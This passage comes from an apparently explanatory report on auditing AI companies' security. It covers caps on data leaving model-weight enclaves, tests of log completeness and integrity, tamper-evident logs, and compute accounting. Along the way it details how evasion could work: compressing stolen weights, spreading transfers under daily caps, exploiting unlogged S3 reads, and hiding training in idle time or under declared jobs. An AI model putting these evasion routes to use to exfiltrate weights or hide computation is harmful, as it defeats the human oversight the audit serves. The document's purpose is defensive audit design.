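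Companies can reduce this traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that compressing the output would allow a tighter cap, since text generally compresses better than weights. It also sketches a system in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

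The draft also calls for exfiltration tests, which are attempts to get data out. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts to take the weights. A basic test of the cap is to send 1 gigabyte of random data, which software can't compress. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the data arrives sooner, the cap isn't working or the data took a route the cap doesn't cover. The tester should try every connection, including those for backups and remote maintenance, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

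Model weights can also leave on disks. The draft requires transfers that exceed the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, and the boundary device can't count those bytes. The auditor therefore needs a separate log of every disk that leaves, listing its capacity, its contents and the two people who approved the transfer.

### How much time a cap buys

A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time in which anyone could send the weights out. Smaller files take proportionally less time.

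| What the thief sends | 10 gigabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Model compressed to 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| Smaller model, 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| Model compressed to 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |

The compressed sizes come from Brown and colleagues, who report that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality by using computing power to restore the model afterwards. At an initial two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would shrink to 125 gigabytes at the lower ratio and 20 gigabytes at the higher. The evidence for the higher ratio is weaker. In the main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test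 at roughly 16-fold compression. A model with 7 billion parameters, restored with much less training, lost about 9 points at only 7-fold compression. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily, but did not fully test one. A cautious company would still base its cap on 20 gigabytes, and on the smallest model in the enclave that it wants to protect.

Even the slowest cap in the table only delays a theft. At 1 megabit per second, up to 10.8 gigabytes can leave each day. Traffic could stay within that daily limit for all 92 days from July to September and still total 994 gigabytes, almost the whole model. Over a year it could reach 3.9 terabytes. An auditor who checks each day's traffic therefore also has to add up the daily totals, as nuclear inspectors add up material balances over several years.

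The illustrative limit of 10 gigabytes in any 30 days is much stricter. Sending the full model would take more than eight years at that rate, but sending a 20-gigabyte version would take only about two months. The auditor therefore also needs to know how much data has left the enclave since the model entered it. Once that total exceeds the size of a usable copy, the auditor can no longer use volume alone to rule out theft, and the company has to explain what the data was.

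One way to set a limit is to match outgoing messages to requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server running a model send data only in response to outside requests, with quotas and fixed formats for all outgoing data. The limit for unmatched messages can then be zero. A thief could still send the requests and hide stolen data in the responses, so the paper combines this rule with traffic monitoring and checks on customers' identities.

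### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding weights. Anthropic expected to tighten these limits until it would be very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. The document gives no figure for the limits, so an outside reader can't do the arithmetic above for Anthropic's models. An auditor needs to see the figure, although it is reasonable to keep it from attackers.

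Introducing the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, and the company said this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. An auditor could ask any company with such limits for the resulting map of data flows and compare it with the inventory.

Access to the weights required a physical security key, a written reason and a second person's approval at the time of the request, and permission expired automatically. Anthropic also blocked unapproved programs on employees' devices and required cryptographic signatures on changes to sensitive code. These protections were not meant to stop state hackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic's announcement, *activating asl3 protections*, listed protection against more sophisticated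 insiders as an area for further work.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, wrote that other developers had promised less. He wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have revised their frameworks since. Among other measures, Nevo proposes limits on data rates and protection against copying in every interface to the weights, including those that employees use.

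### The cost to research and training

Experts disagree about whether caps are worth having, and RAND reported a "heated debate" in 2024. Some of its interviewees considered rate limits extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought rate limits were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

The objection is strongest for training spread across several sites. Data centres that train one model together must repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full exchange is 1 terabyte, which would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules, which confine each weight enclave to a single facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves. They mention carrying updates between sites on disks once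 a day as a speculative alternative for some kinds of training, and they ask for better ideas.

Research on a model's internal workings also produces a lot of data. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who records 1.6 megabytes of internal values per token would collect 1.6 gigabytes from a 1,000-token text. Moving that data out of the enclave at 1 megabit per second would take more than three and a half hours. The draft proposes doing this work inside the enclave, but the ban on interactive coding there would slow it down. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that compartmentalising information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

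These drawbacks matter to an auditor because they give staff a reason to ask for exceptions. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks. If a company lifts a 1-megabit-per-second cap for one hour so a team can move a dataset at 10 gigabits per second, up to 4.5 terabytes can leave in that hour, more than the cap would allow in a year. The auditor should ask for a list of every exception, with its start, end and approvers, and compare it with the traffic counter. She should also count the bytes sent during exceptions toward the cumulative total, since a company that leaves them out could report full compliance for a year in which the whole model left its network.

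## Testing that the log is complete, accurate and unaltered

An auditor has to test the log before she compares any readings with the limits. She should look for missing entries first, because checking the clocks is of little use if the log covers only half the machines. She then tests whether the entries are accurate, and finally whether anyone has altered the log.

### Matching the inventory to the log sources

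The auditor starts from the inventory of everything that can reach the weights and checks whether each item sends entries to the company's log store. In an invented example, the inventory lists 60 machines and the log store has received entries from 59 sources, but only 57 names appear on both lists. Three machines in the inventory never sent an entry, and two sources aren't in the inventory. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that one machine was missing. One of the silent machines might be a backup server that nobody connected to the log store. The inventory also needs more work, because it omits the other two sources.

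She then repeats the comparison for each kind of log, because a server may record logins but not file reads. If each of the 60 machines should record logins, file access and programs run, she should find 180 logs. Each log should begin on the day the machine first had access to the weights. If a server joined the weight enclave on October 3 and its file log begins on October 19, the first 16 days are missing, and she can find that gap only by comparing the log with the inventory.

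### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Sequence numbers make some gaps easy to find. If a machine numbers its entries and the log jumps from 48,211 to 48,391, 179 entries are missing. The machine has to assign the numbers itself, because if the central log store numbers entries on arrival, an entry lost on the way never gets a number and the sequence has no gap. Auditors also can't use numbering to detect that someone cut off the end of a log, since no later number follows the missing ones.

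A regular "still alive" signal like the badge reader's, called a heartbeat, covers that case and also machines that seldom have anything to record. Its interval determines the shortest gap an auditor can be sure of finding. On some systems, one program sends the heartbeat and another records file reads, so the heartbeat can continue after the recorder has crashed. It's safer to have a script open a harmless test file every minute, because the resulting entry takes the same path as one for a real read.

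CloudTrail records activity in customers' accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that a customer who turns on integrity validation receives a signed "digest file" every hour, listing the log files delivered in that hour. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so over a 92-day quarter an auditor should find 2,208 digests for each region the company uses.

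If someone switches off logging or validation for eight days, about 192 digests will be missing. The first digest after the restart is a "starting digest", which has empty fields where the previous digest would be described. A starting digest in the middle of the audit period shows when recording or validation resumed, and the auditor can ask who stopped it and why. The series can also look broken for a while for innocent reasons. AWS warns that a service disruption or a mistake in the storage permissions can delay digests, and the service may later deliver them out of order.

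Partial losses are harder to detect than complete ones. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes Microsoft's account of a loss that began around 23:00 UTC on September 2, 2024. A fix to Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in one of its monitoring programs, and some copies of that program failed to upload their data properly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the problem affected more than two weeks of logs from several security products. Microsoft said it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been told.

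A customer who checked only that some entries arrived each day might have missed this partial loss. Heartbeats make such a loss measurable. If only 980 of a machine's 1,440 daily heartbeats arrive, the log has lost about a third of them and probably a similar share of its other entries.

### Checking the query behind the extract

The full log of a large company may run to billions of entries, so the auditor usually works from an extract. An employee queries the log store, and the auditor receives the matching entries in a spreadsheet. This extract can omit relevant entries even when the log is complete. The query may cover only one of three regions, or leave out the automated accounts that do most of the reading. Some tools also stop at a maximum number of rows, so the auditor should check whether an extract of exactly 10,000 entries was cut off.

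Time zones cause a less obvious error. If an employee in California asks for everything from October 1 to December 31 and the log store interprets the dates as UTC, the extract will end at 16:00 California time on December 31 and omit the last eight hours of the year. A thief might well choose those hours because they are quiet on New Year's Eve. The extract will also lack entries that reached the log store after the employee ran the query.

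The auditor should read the query that produced the extract and either rerun it from her own read-only account or watch someone else run it. She can compare the number of rows in the extract with a separate count for the same period. She should also check the extract for an event she already knows about. For example, if she opened a test file at 15:20 on November 12 and the extract is meant to cover such events, it must include that one.

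### A log with no gaps that omits a whole class of events

A log can pass all of these tests and still hold no record of anyone reading the weights. This can happen with CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, when the weights are in S3, the AWS storage service where many companies keep large files. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* classifies reading, writing and deleting a stored file as "data events", which CloudTrail does not log unless the customer turns this on. AWS's *Logging data events* adds that these events are often numerous and cost extra to log, so a company has an ordinary reason not to log them.

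Suppose a company keeps its weights in S3 and leaves CloudTrail on its default settings, which don't record reads of stored files. The log shows every change to the account's configuration, and all 2,208 digests are present and valid. If a thief downloads the weight file with a stolen password, the log will have no entry for the download. The auditor would find no gap, because no entry is expected under these settings.

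Key releases can also be missing from the log. CloudTrail records them by default, but AWS's *Logging management events* describes a setting that excludes every event from the key management service, including decryption. A company that chose this setting to reduce log volume would lose the second count of weight reads that the key log provides.

The auditor therefore needs a record of the logging settings throughout the period, including every change. Brundage and colleagues list configuration drift, meaning changes in settings over time, among the things auditors should monitor continuously and automatically.

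Documentation is not enough either, because software sometimes fails to record what its maker says it records. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test by the security company Datadog. Researchers performed several administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours for late entries and searched the log. Four kinds of action were missing. Microsoft corrected the fault, and a retest in October 2025 found all four. By November, the logging of two had become unreliable again, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. An auditor who tested only in October would have reached a conclusion that was out of date within weeks. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes another flaw in an AI assistant, since fixed, that undermined companies' records of file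 access.

For model weights, the auditor's test actions should include reading a test file stored beside the weights, copying it, changing its permissions, releasing its key and restoring it from backup. She should perform each action through every route that staff can use, because a command typed on the storage server may not appear in the web interface's log.

### Checking the clocks

Clock errors matter most when the order of two events decides whether someone broke a rule. Suppose two people approve access to a file at 14:00:02 and the storage system opens it at 14:00:05. If the approval system's clock is six seconds fast, its log shows 14:00:08, and the approval appears to have come three seconds after the access. An auditor who trusted the clocks would report a breach that never happened. If the approval system's clock were slow instead, an approval given after the access could appear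 to have come before it, and the auditor could miss a real breach.

The auditor can measure each clock's error by comparing it with her own reference clock, then repeat the comparison a week later to check for drift. A clock that gains one second a day is 30 seconds fast after a month without correction. She can't reliably infer last March's error from today's, so she also needs records of when each machine synchronised its clock. If a correction set a clock back, the same minute may appear twice in the log, and sequence numbers then show the order of events more reliably than timestamps.

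Many systems record both when an event happened and when its entry reached the log store. A long delay between the two is worth investigating because someone could have edited the entry before it reached protected storage, although the cause may be a slow network.

### Comparing with an independent measurement

For some readings, the auditor can install her own instrument beside the company's, as inspectors did in vaccine refrigerators. The best place is probably the boundary of the weight enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues already want companies to count outgoing data. The auditor can put a splitter on the outgoing fibre, attach her own counter and compare its totals with the company's. Two weeks of 15-minute totals give her 1,344 pairs.

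The pattern of the differences can help explain them. If the company's figure is always 4 percent lower, its counter may leave out the addressing information that networks add to each packet. If 1,340 pairs match and four differ widely, she should find out what was running at those four times.

How often an instrument takes a reading determines what it can miss. If an event starts at a random time, the chance that a regular spot check coincides with it is

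**length of the event ÷ time between checks**

up to a maximum of 100 percent. A two-hour event has a 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent, chance of coinciding with a check made every 12 hours. A logger that takes a reading every 15 minutes is certain to catch it, because about eight readings fall within any two hours.

The formula assumes that the thief doesn't know the timetable. Checking at random times, as nuclear inspectors do, removes that weakness. It lowers the chance of detection only slightly, to about 16 percent for a two-hour event with two checks a day.

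Even checking the current network speed every 15 minutes is too infrequent to reliably catch the theft of weights over a fast connection. At 10 gigabits per second, a 1-terabyte model takes 800 seconds to send, so the checks have an 89 percent chance of catching the transfer. A copy compressed to 125 gigabytes takes 100 seconds, and the chance falls to 11 percent. For a 20-gigabyte copy, it is under 2 percent.

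A cumulative counter avoids this problem. It adds up every byte that passes, as a household electricity meter adds up units, so a reading taken hours later still includes the stolen data. The auditor should check whether the log records cumulative totals and how large the counter is. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 gigabytes, which takes under four seconds at this speed, so readings 15 minutes apart wouldn't show how much data had passed. A 64-bit counter wouldn't fill up for centuries.

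### Reconciling two logs of the same event

Many events leave entries in more than one system. When a server loads weights, for example, the storage system should log a transfer out and the server should log a transfer in. The auditor can pair these entries by file, size and time, allowing for the clock errors she has measured.

In a hypothetical audit, the storage system logs 1,288 transfers and the servers log 1,285. The auditor can pair 1,279, leaving nine unmatched in the storage log and six in the servers' logs. Five of the unmatched entries on each side turn out to be the same transfers, which didn't match because one server's clock was 40 minutes slow. That leaves four transfers that appear only in the storage log and one that appears only in a server's log. The four may have gone to an unlisted machine. The other transfer is just as worrying, because the server may have loaded weights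 from a copy that isn't in the inventory.

The two logs also have to be independent of each other. If both come from the same recording program, a fault in it affects both.

### Hash functions and hash chains

These checks can't rule out that someone rewrote an entry months ago. Administrators can often edit stored files, and a careful one can change a second log to match. The auditor needs a way to show that the entries she reads in December are the same as they were in July, without keeping a full copy herself.

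A hash function calculates a short code from a file or message of any length. SHA-256, which CloudTrail uses, always produces a 256-bit code. The word "hello" gives a code that begins with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 code. If a file's code matches the one an auditor wrote down in July, she can be confident that the file has not changed since then.

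In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the hash before it, so the final hash depends on every entry in the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version for AI developers that records events such as the approval of a model for release. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the position of the first entry that doesn't match.

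A hash chain alone doesn't protect against the person who runs the log. That person can change entry 500, recalculate every hash from there to the end and hand over a chain that passes the check. An ordinary computer can recalculate the hashes for a million entries in seconds. The person could also delete the last thousand entries, since the shorter chain is still valid. The auditor can detect either change if they already hold a hash from a later point in the original chain and know how many entries it covers.

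*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect a log with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, hashes that key to make the next one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key and can't, in practice, reverse the hashing to recover earlier ones. The intruder can delete the morning's entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log.

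Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no method can protect entries written after an intruder takes over the logging machine, because the intruder then decides what it writes. They also pointed out that a logging machine with a reliable, fast and permanent connection could send each entry to the trusted machine at once. Data centres have such connections, so immediately copying entries to a separate log store is usually the simplest defence against an intruder.

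Their scheme assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it. That suits a company worried about hackers, but not an auditor, who has to consider that the company itself may be lying. A dishonest company could save the first key before the machine destroyed it and later rewrite the whole log with valid codes.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party running the log is untrustworthy from the start. That party has to keep proving its honesty to outsiders, at least one of whom must be honest. The proofs rely on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

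For example, a log might have four entries, with hashes A, B, C and D in that order. Hashing A and B together gives AB, hashing C and D together gives CD, and hashing AB and CD together gives the tree head, a single code for the whole log.

```
          tree head
          /       \
        AB         CD
       /  \       /  \
      A    B     C    D
      |    |     |    |
      1    2     3    4
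```

Suppose entry 3 records that a backup account read the weight file, and the auditor already holds the tree head. The company gives her entry 3 and two hashes, D and AB. She hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the tree head, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the company calculated it. This check, called an inclusion proof, doesn't require her to see the other three entries or trust the company.

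A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log had three entries, which was the hash of AB and C. The log now has four entries and a new head. The company gives her AB, C and D. She combines AB with C and should get her old head. Then she combines C with D, combines AB with the result, and should get the new head. If both match, the company has added an entry and left the first three unchanged. If it had altered entry 2, then B and AB would have changed, and no set of hashes would give both heads.

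The proofs stay small as the log grows because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. Crosby and Wallach report that for a log of 80 million events, a proof from their prototype took 3 kilobytes, while a plain hash chain might require 800 megabytes.

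Their design also lets an auditor check that a search of the log is complete. Each point in the tree carries a summary of what lies below it, so she can confirm that the branches left out of an extract hold no matching entries. A company can delete old entries under an agreed rule and still prove that it removed no others, which would help where privacy law or cost limits how long it keeps logs.

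Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that a system designed for small networked sensors handled more than 130,000 entries a second and used under 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

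Merkle trees came into wide use through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can check whether somebody has obtained a certificate in its name. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system protects billions of certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the exact rules for building the tree and checking its proofs. For example, before hashing, a log puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

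When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log can't later supply an inclusion proof, the timestamp is evidence that the log hasn't worked as required. An AI company could give similar receipts to the people who approve access to model weights. An approver whose receipt had no matching entry could then show that the entry was missing.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness, which is that a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people. A company could keep one tree for its own security staff and another, with damaging entries left out, for the auditor. Each tree would pass every test of inclusion and consistency. Someone can discover the deception only by comparing the tree heads that the two groups received.

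Witnesses are outside parties that make this comparison routine. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a new tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the heads it signed before. One honest witness can establish that a log only adds entries, but several are better for ruling out a second version of the log. Suppose an auditor accepts a head only if three out of five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three must share a member, so two conflicting heads could both qualify only if at least one witness signed both. If she required only two signatures, the groups might not overlap, and the company could get conflicting heads accepted without any witness signing both.

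Transparency.dev reported 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single team was responsible for all of them, so they offer less independence than 15 separately run witnesses would. In 2026 the project's website still described its production witness as in preparation. For a private log, an AI company could instead ask its auditor, its cloud provider and a regulator to act as witnesses. They would see only tree heads, which reveal nothing useful about the entries.

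An auditor can do much of this alone. A year of hourly tree heads takes up about 280 kilobytes before signatures. Like the nuclear inspectors' mailbox declarations, the saved heads commit the company to its figures before it knows which ones the auditor will check. The company can still rewrite an entry undetected until the first head covering it reaches someone outside, so hourly heads leave up to an hour for tampering. If the auditor received her first head on July 1, it fixes the entries for January to June as they stood that day and can't reveal changes made before then.

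The auditor also has to check the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log, even if it is well designed.

### Cloud services and AI systems

Each CloudTrail digest contains the hashes of an hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a hash chain. AWS signs them with a private key that the customer doesn't have. An AI company that rents storage from AWS can therefore delete the files but can't forge a digest. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* points out that turning the feature on doesn't check the files; someone has to run the validation. The auditor should do this herself. If the validation finds that a log file is invalid, the file changed after delivery. If a digest's own signature is invalid, AWS advises that nobody can draw conclusions about any of the log files it lists.

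*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents, notes that this system depends on trust in AWS, which fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. An AI company that runs its own data centres may be in the same position, because it would hold the signing key for its own logs. The auditor would then need tree heads held by an outside party.

Software publishers record signatures on their programs in Rekor, a public Merkle tree log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Sigstore reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue adopted its method for signing AI models in July 2025. The current version of Rekor has witnesses built in, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*. It also starts a new log every year, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, so an audit period that crosses January 1 needs tree heads from two logs. A Rekor record can help show that a model file is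 the one its publisher signed, but it doesn't show who copied the file.

Researchers are now applying the same methods to AI agents. *Right to History* proposes logging agents' actions at the operating-system level in a Merkle tree. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies whether a system has safely stored the record of each decision before it acknowledges the request, and how much overhead this adds. An auditor should likewise check whether the record of each read of the model weights is safely stored before the file is released. If the storage system releases the file first and writes the log entry a second later, a crash in between could leave no record of the read.

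### Write-once storage and separation of duties

Tamper-evident logs reveal deletion but can't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey noted that prevention requires hardware that can't erase what it records, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Companies now mostly use ordinary disks with software that blocks changes until a set date. They also separate duties, so that the people who run the monitored systems can't administer the log.

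| Protection | What it achieves | How it can fail | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Keeps entries until a set date | Someone with full administrator rights or access to the disks gets round the software | Try to delete a test entry from the most powerful account |
| Separation of duties | Keeps one dishonest administrator from both acting and editing the record | Two people collude, or one person controls both teams | Compare the two lists of administrators, including emergency accounts |
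| Tamper-evident log with outside tree heads | Reveals changes and deletions | Nobody checks the proofs, or the heads leave the company too late | Request proofs against heads saved earlier |

The three methods work best together. If an administrator deletes the whole log, tree heads prove that it existed but can't restore its entries. Write-once storage at another site would preserve the entries, but if the company also controls that site, the auditor needs the tree heads to show that nobody replaced them. Separation of duties is the cheapest of the three but protects least against a deceitful company, because the company's managers can give orders to both teams.

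### False entries, missing events and attestation

The proofs cannot show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. If an administrator makes the storage system record a theft as a routine backup, the false entry enters the tree like any other, and every later proof will confirm that nobody has altered it. Witnesses don't help, because they never look at the contents. The proofs also cannot show that a machine logged every event, because an inclusion proof needs an entry to start from. If CloudTrail's settings excluded a read, there is no entry to check. The auditor has to rely on the earlier tests for both problems.

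Attestation gives the auditor some evidence about the machine that produced the log entries. The maker builds a secret key into a chip. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip stores the hashes. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. She checks the signature against the maker's public key and the hashes against a list of approved programs. The random number prevents the company from replaying a statement the chip signed earlier.

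The company can also set the chip to release a log-signing key only if the approved logging program is running. A valid signature then shows that the entry came from that program on that chip. To get a false entry signed, an administrator would have to feed the program false information or find a flaw in it.

Attestation usually describes the software at start-up, so it can miss an attack on the running program. Even an approved program may omit events, as Microsoft's did. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned code. An auditor can ask for the results and repeat the test on a few chips she chooses.

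Thiergart and colleagues also note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks. Researchers have published such attacks on trusted chips. Physical attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary security because the audited company has the chips in its own building and can work on them for as long as it likes. Seals and cameras on the racks would make an attack riskier, but they would not stop a machine that isn't in the inventory from reading the weights without producing an attestation.

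## Reconciling the use of computing power

A secret training run may never read the stored weights, so even a complete and unaltered access log could hold no trace of it. It would still occupy chips. An auditor can therefore add up the time the company's chips could have worked and subtract every recorded use, much as nuclear inspectors calculate a material balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip for one hour:

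**installed chips × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + maintenance + unexplained remainder**

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 AI chips and the auditor checks a period of 30 days.

| Term | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 × 24 × 30) | 7,200,000 |
| Recorded jobs | 6,200,000 |
| Idle time | 600,000 |
| Maintenance | 200,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 200,000 |

The remainder is 2.8 percent of the total. It could mean that 278 chips did unrecorded work all month, or that the whole cluster did so for 20 hours, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each rack and each day. A small shortfall spread evenly over the cluster is probably a bookkeeping problem. For example, the software that assigns jobs to chips may start counting a job's time only after the job has loaded. If a typical job occupies 100 chips for six minutes while it loads, 20,000 jobs would account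 for the whole remainder. If the missing hours all come from the same few racks, the auditor should ask the company for a fuller explanation.

### What the remainder could have computed

Legal thresholds are set in arithmetic operations, so the auditor has to convert chip-hours into operations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, multiply the number of chips by the seconds they worked, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they reached. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 chip-hours come to 200,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 2.9 × 10^23 operations.

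The remainder is about one thirty-fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 0.3 percent of California's threshold of 10^26. At the same rate, the company would need almost three years to reach the EU threshold, but with 100,000 chips, the same 2.8 percent would pass it in the fourth month. However, the remainder exceeds 10^23 operations, which the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 used as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards can take far less than these amounts, so an auditor can't dismiss a remainder just because it is below a threshold.

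Measurement error limits what the auditor can conclude. If the job total has a standard deviation of 60,000 chip-hours, the idle total has one of 80,000 and the other figures are exact, the remainder has a standard deviation of 100,000. The remainder of 200,000 chip-hours is then two standard deviations from zero, which is the usual threshold for an alarm, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to 400,000. Converting chip-hours to operations adds more uncertainty, because halving the assumed utilisation halves the estimated number of operations.

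It is better to do the balance in chip-hours and convert to operations only at the end. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. In a balance of operations, that harmless difference would be 17 times as large as the remainder in the example.

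False entries in the other terms could hide much more computation than the remainder could. If the 600,000 chip-hours recorded as idle were spent on training, they would supply 8.6 × 10^23 operations, three times as much. A hidden program could also share chips with recorded jobs. If it used 10 percent of the chips' peak speed during those jobs, it would perform 2.2 × 10^24 operations in the month without adding any chip-hours to the balance. A remainder of zero would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was hidden unless the auditor had also tested the figures used to calculate it.

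### Evidence for each term

| Evidence | Term it supports | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipping records | Installed chips | The company, but suppliers and carriers keep their own copies |
| Serial numbers and physical count | Installed chips | The auditor, if she does the counting |
| Scheduler logs | Jobs and idle time | The company alone |
| Repair records | Maintenance | The company, but chip makers have records of returned chips |
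| Chip telemetry | Jobs and idle time | The company alone |
| Power readings | Jobs and idle time | The electricity supplier for the site, the company for meters inside it |
| Network traffic | Jobs and idle time | The company alone, unless the auditor installs her own equipment |

The number of installed chips is the easiest term to check from outside. The auditor can ask suppliers for their sales records and compare the serial numbers with those in the racks. She also has to allow for replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 percent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year, and a company that reported 400 failures should be able to show where the old chips went.

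A label with the right serial number doesn't prove that a server is still in the facility. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the people present and testing whether the equipment works. Attestation from a powered-on chip is stronger evidence than its label. They also suggest choosing a few chips at random and requiring the owner to send them in within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard if the chips were in another country.

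Scheduler logs record which job had which chips and when. They are the main evidence for the largest term, and nobody outside the company has a copy. Telemetry, meaning chips' readings of their own power draw, temperature and activity, can show that a chip listed as idle was busy. But the company controls the software that reads these values, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that a dishonest operator could invent them or replay readings from an approved job. Telemetry is therefore useful for exposing mistakes and employees' private projects, but it is weak evidence when the company itself may be lying.

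Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so network traffic can show that supposedly separate machines were working on one job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which would intercept this traffic and check it against the declared work. Suitable taps and methods for analysing their data still need development.

### How much a power meter can rule out

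Every operation uses energy, and a company can't easily falsify its electricity supplier's meter. But the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that on NVIDIA A100 chips, the most energy-intensive operations, on high-precision numbers, took about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. A company could declare a job, run it on numbers that take less energy to process, and use the energy it saved for hidden work. The meter would show the same total as for an honest job that used more energy per operation.

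Even when the auditor has confirmed the declared precision, the theoretical limit on hidden work that an energy reading can't exclude is 1.16 times what the chip could do at that precision. The limit exceeds the chip's full capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format. In an actual test, hidden work used 0.41 of a chip's capacity without changing the total energy.

The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the auditor also reruns the declared work on her own chips to measure its energy use. It falls to 0.059 if she can also assume that the hidden work resembles the real AI calculations measured in the paper and that the chip is never cold. Both figures require her to know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably determine. The paper covers only single chips and gives no formula for a data centre. If the lowest figure held for the whole example cluster, 425,000 chip-hours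 of hidden work could still go undetected, more than twice the remainder.

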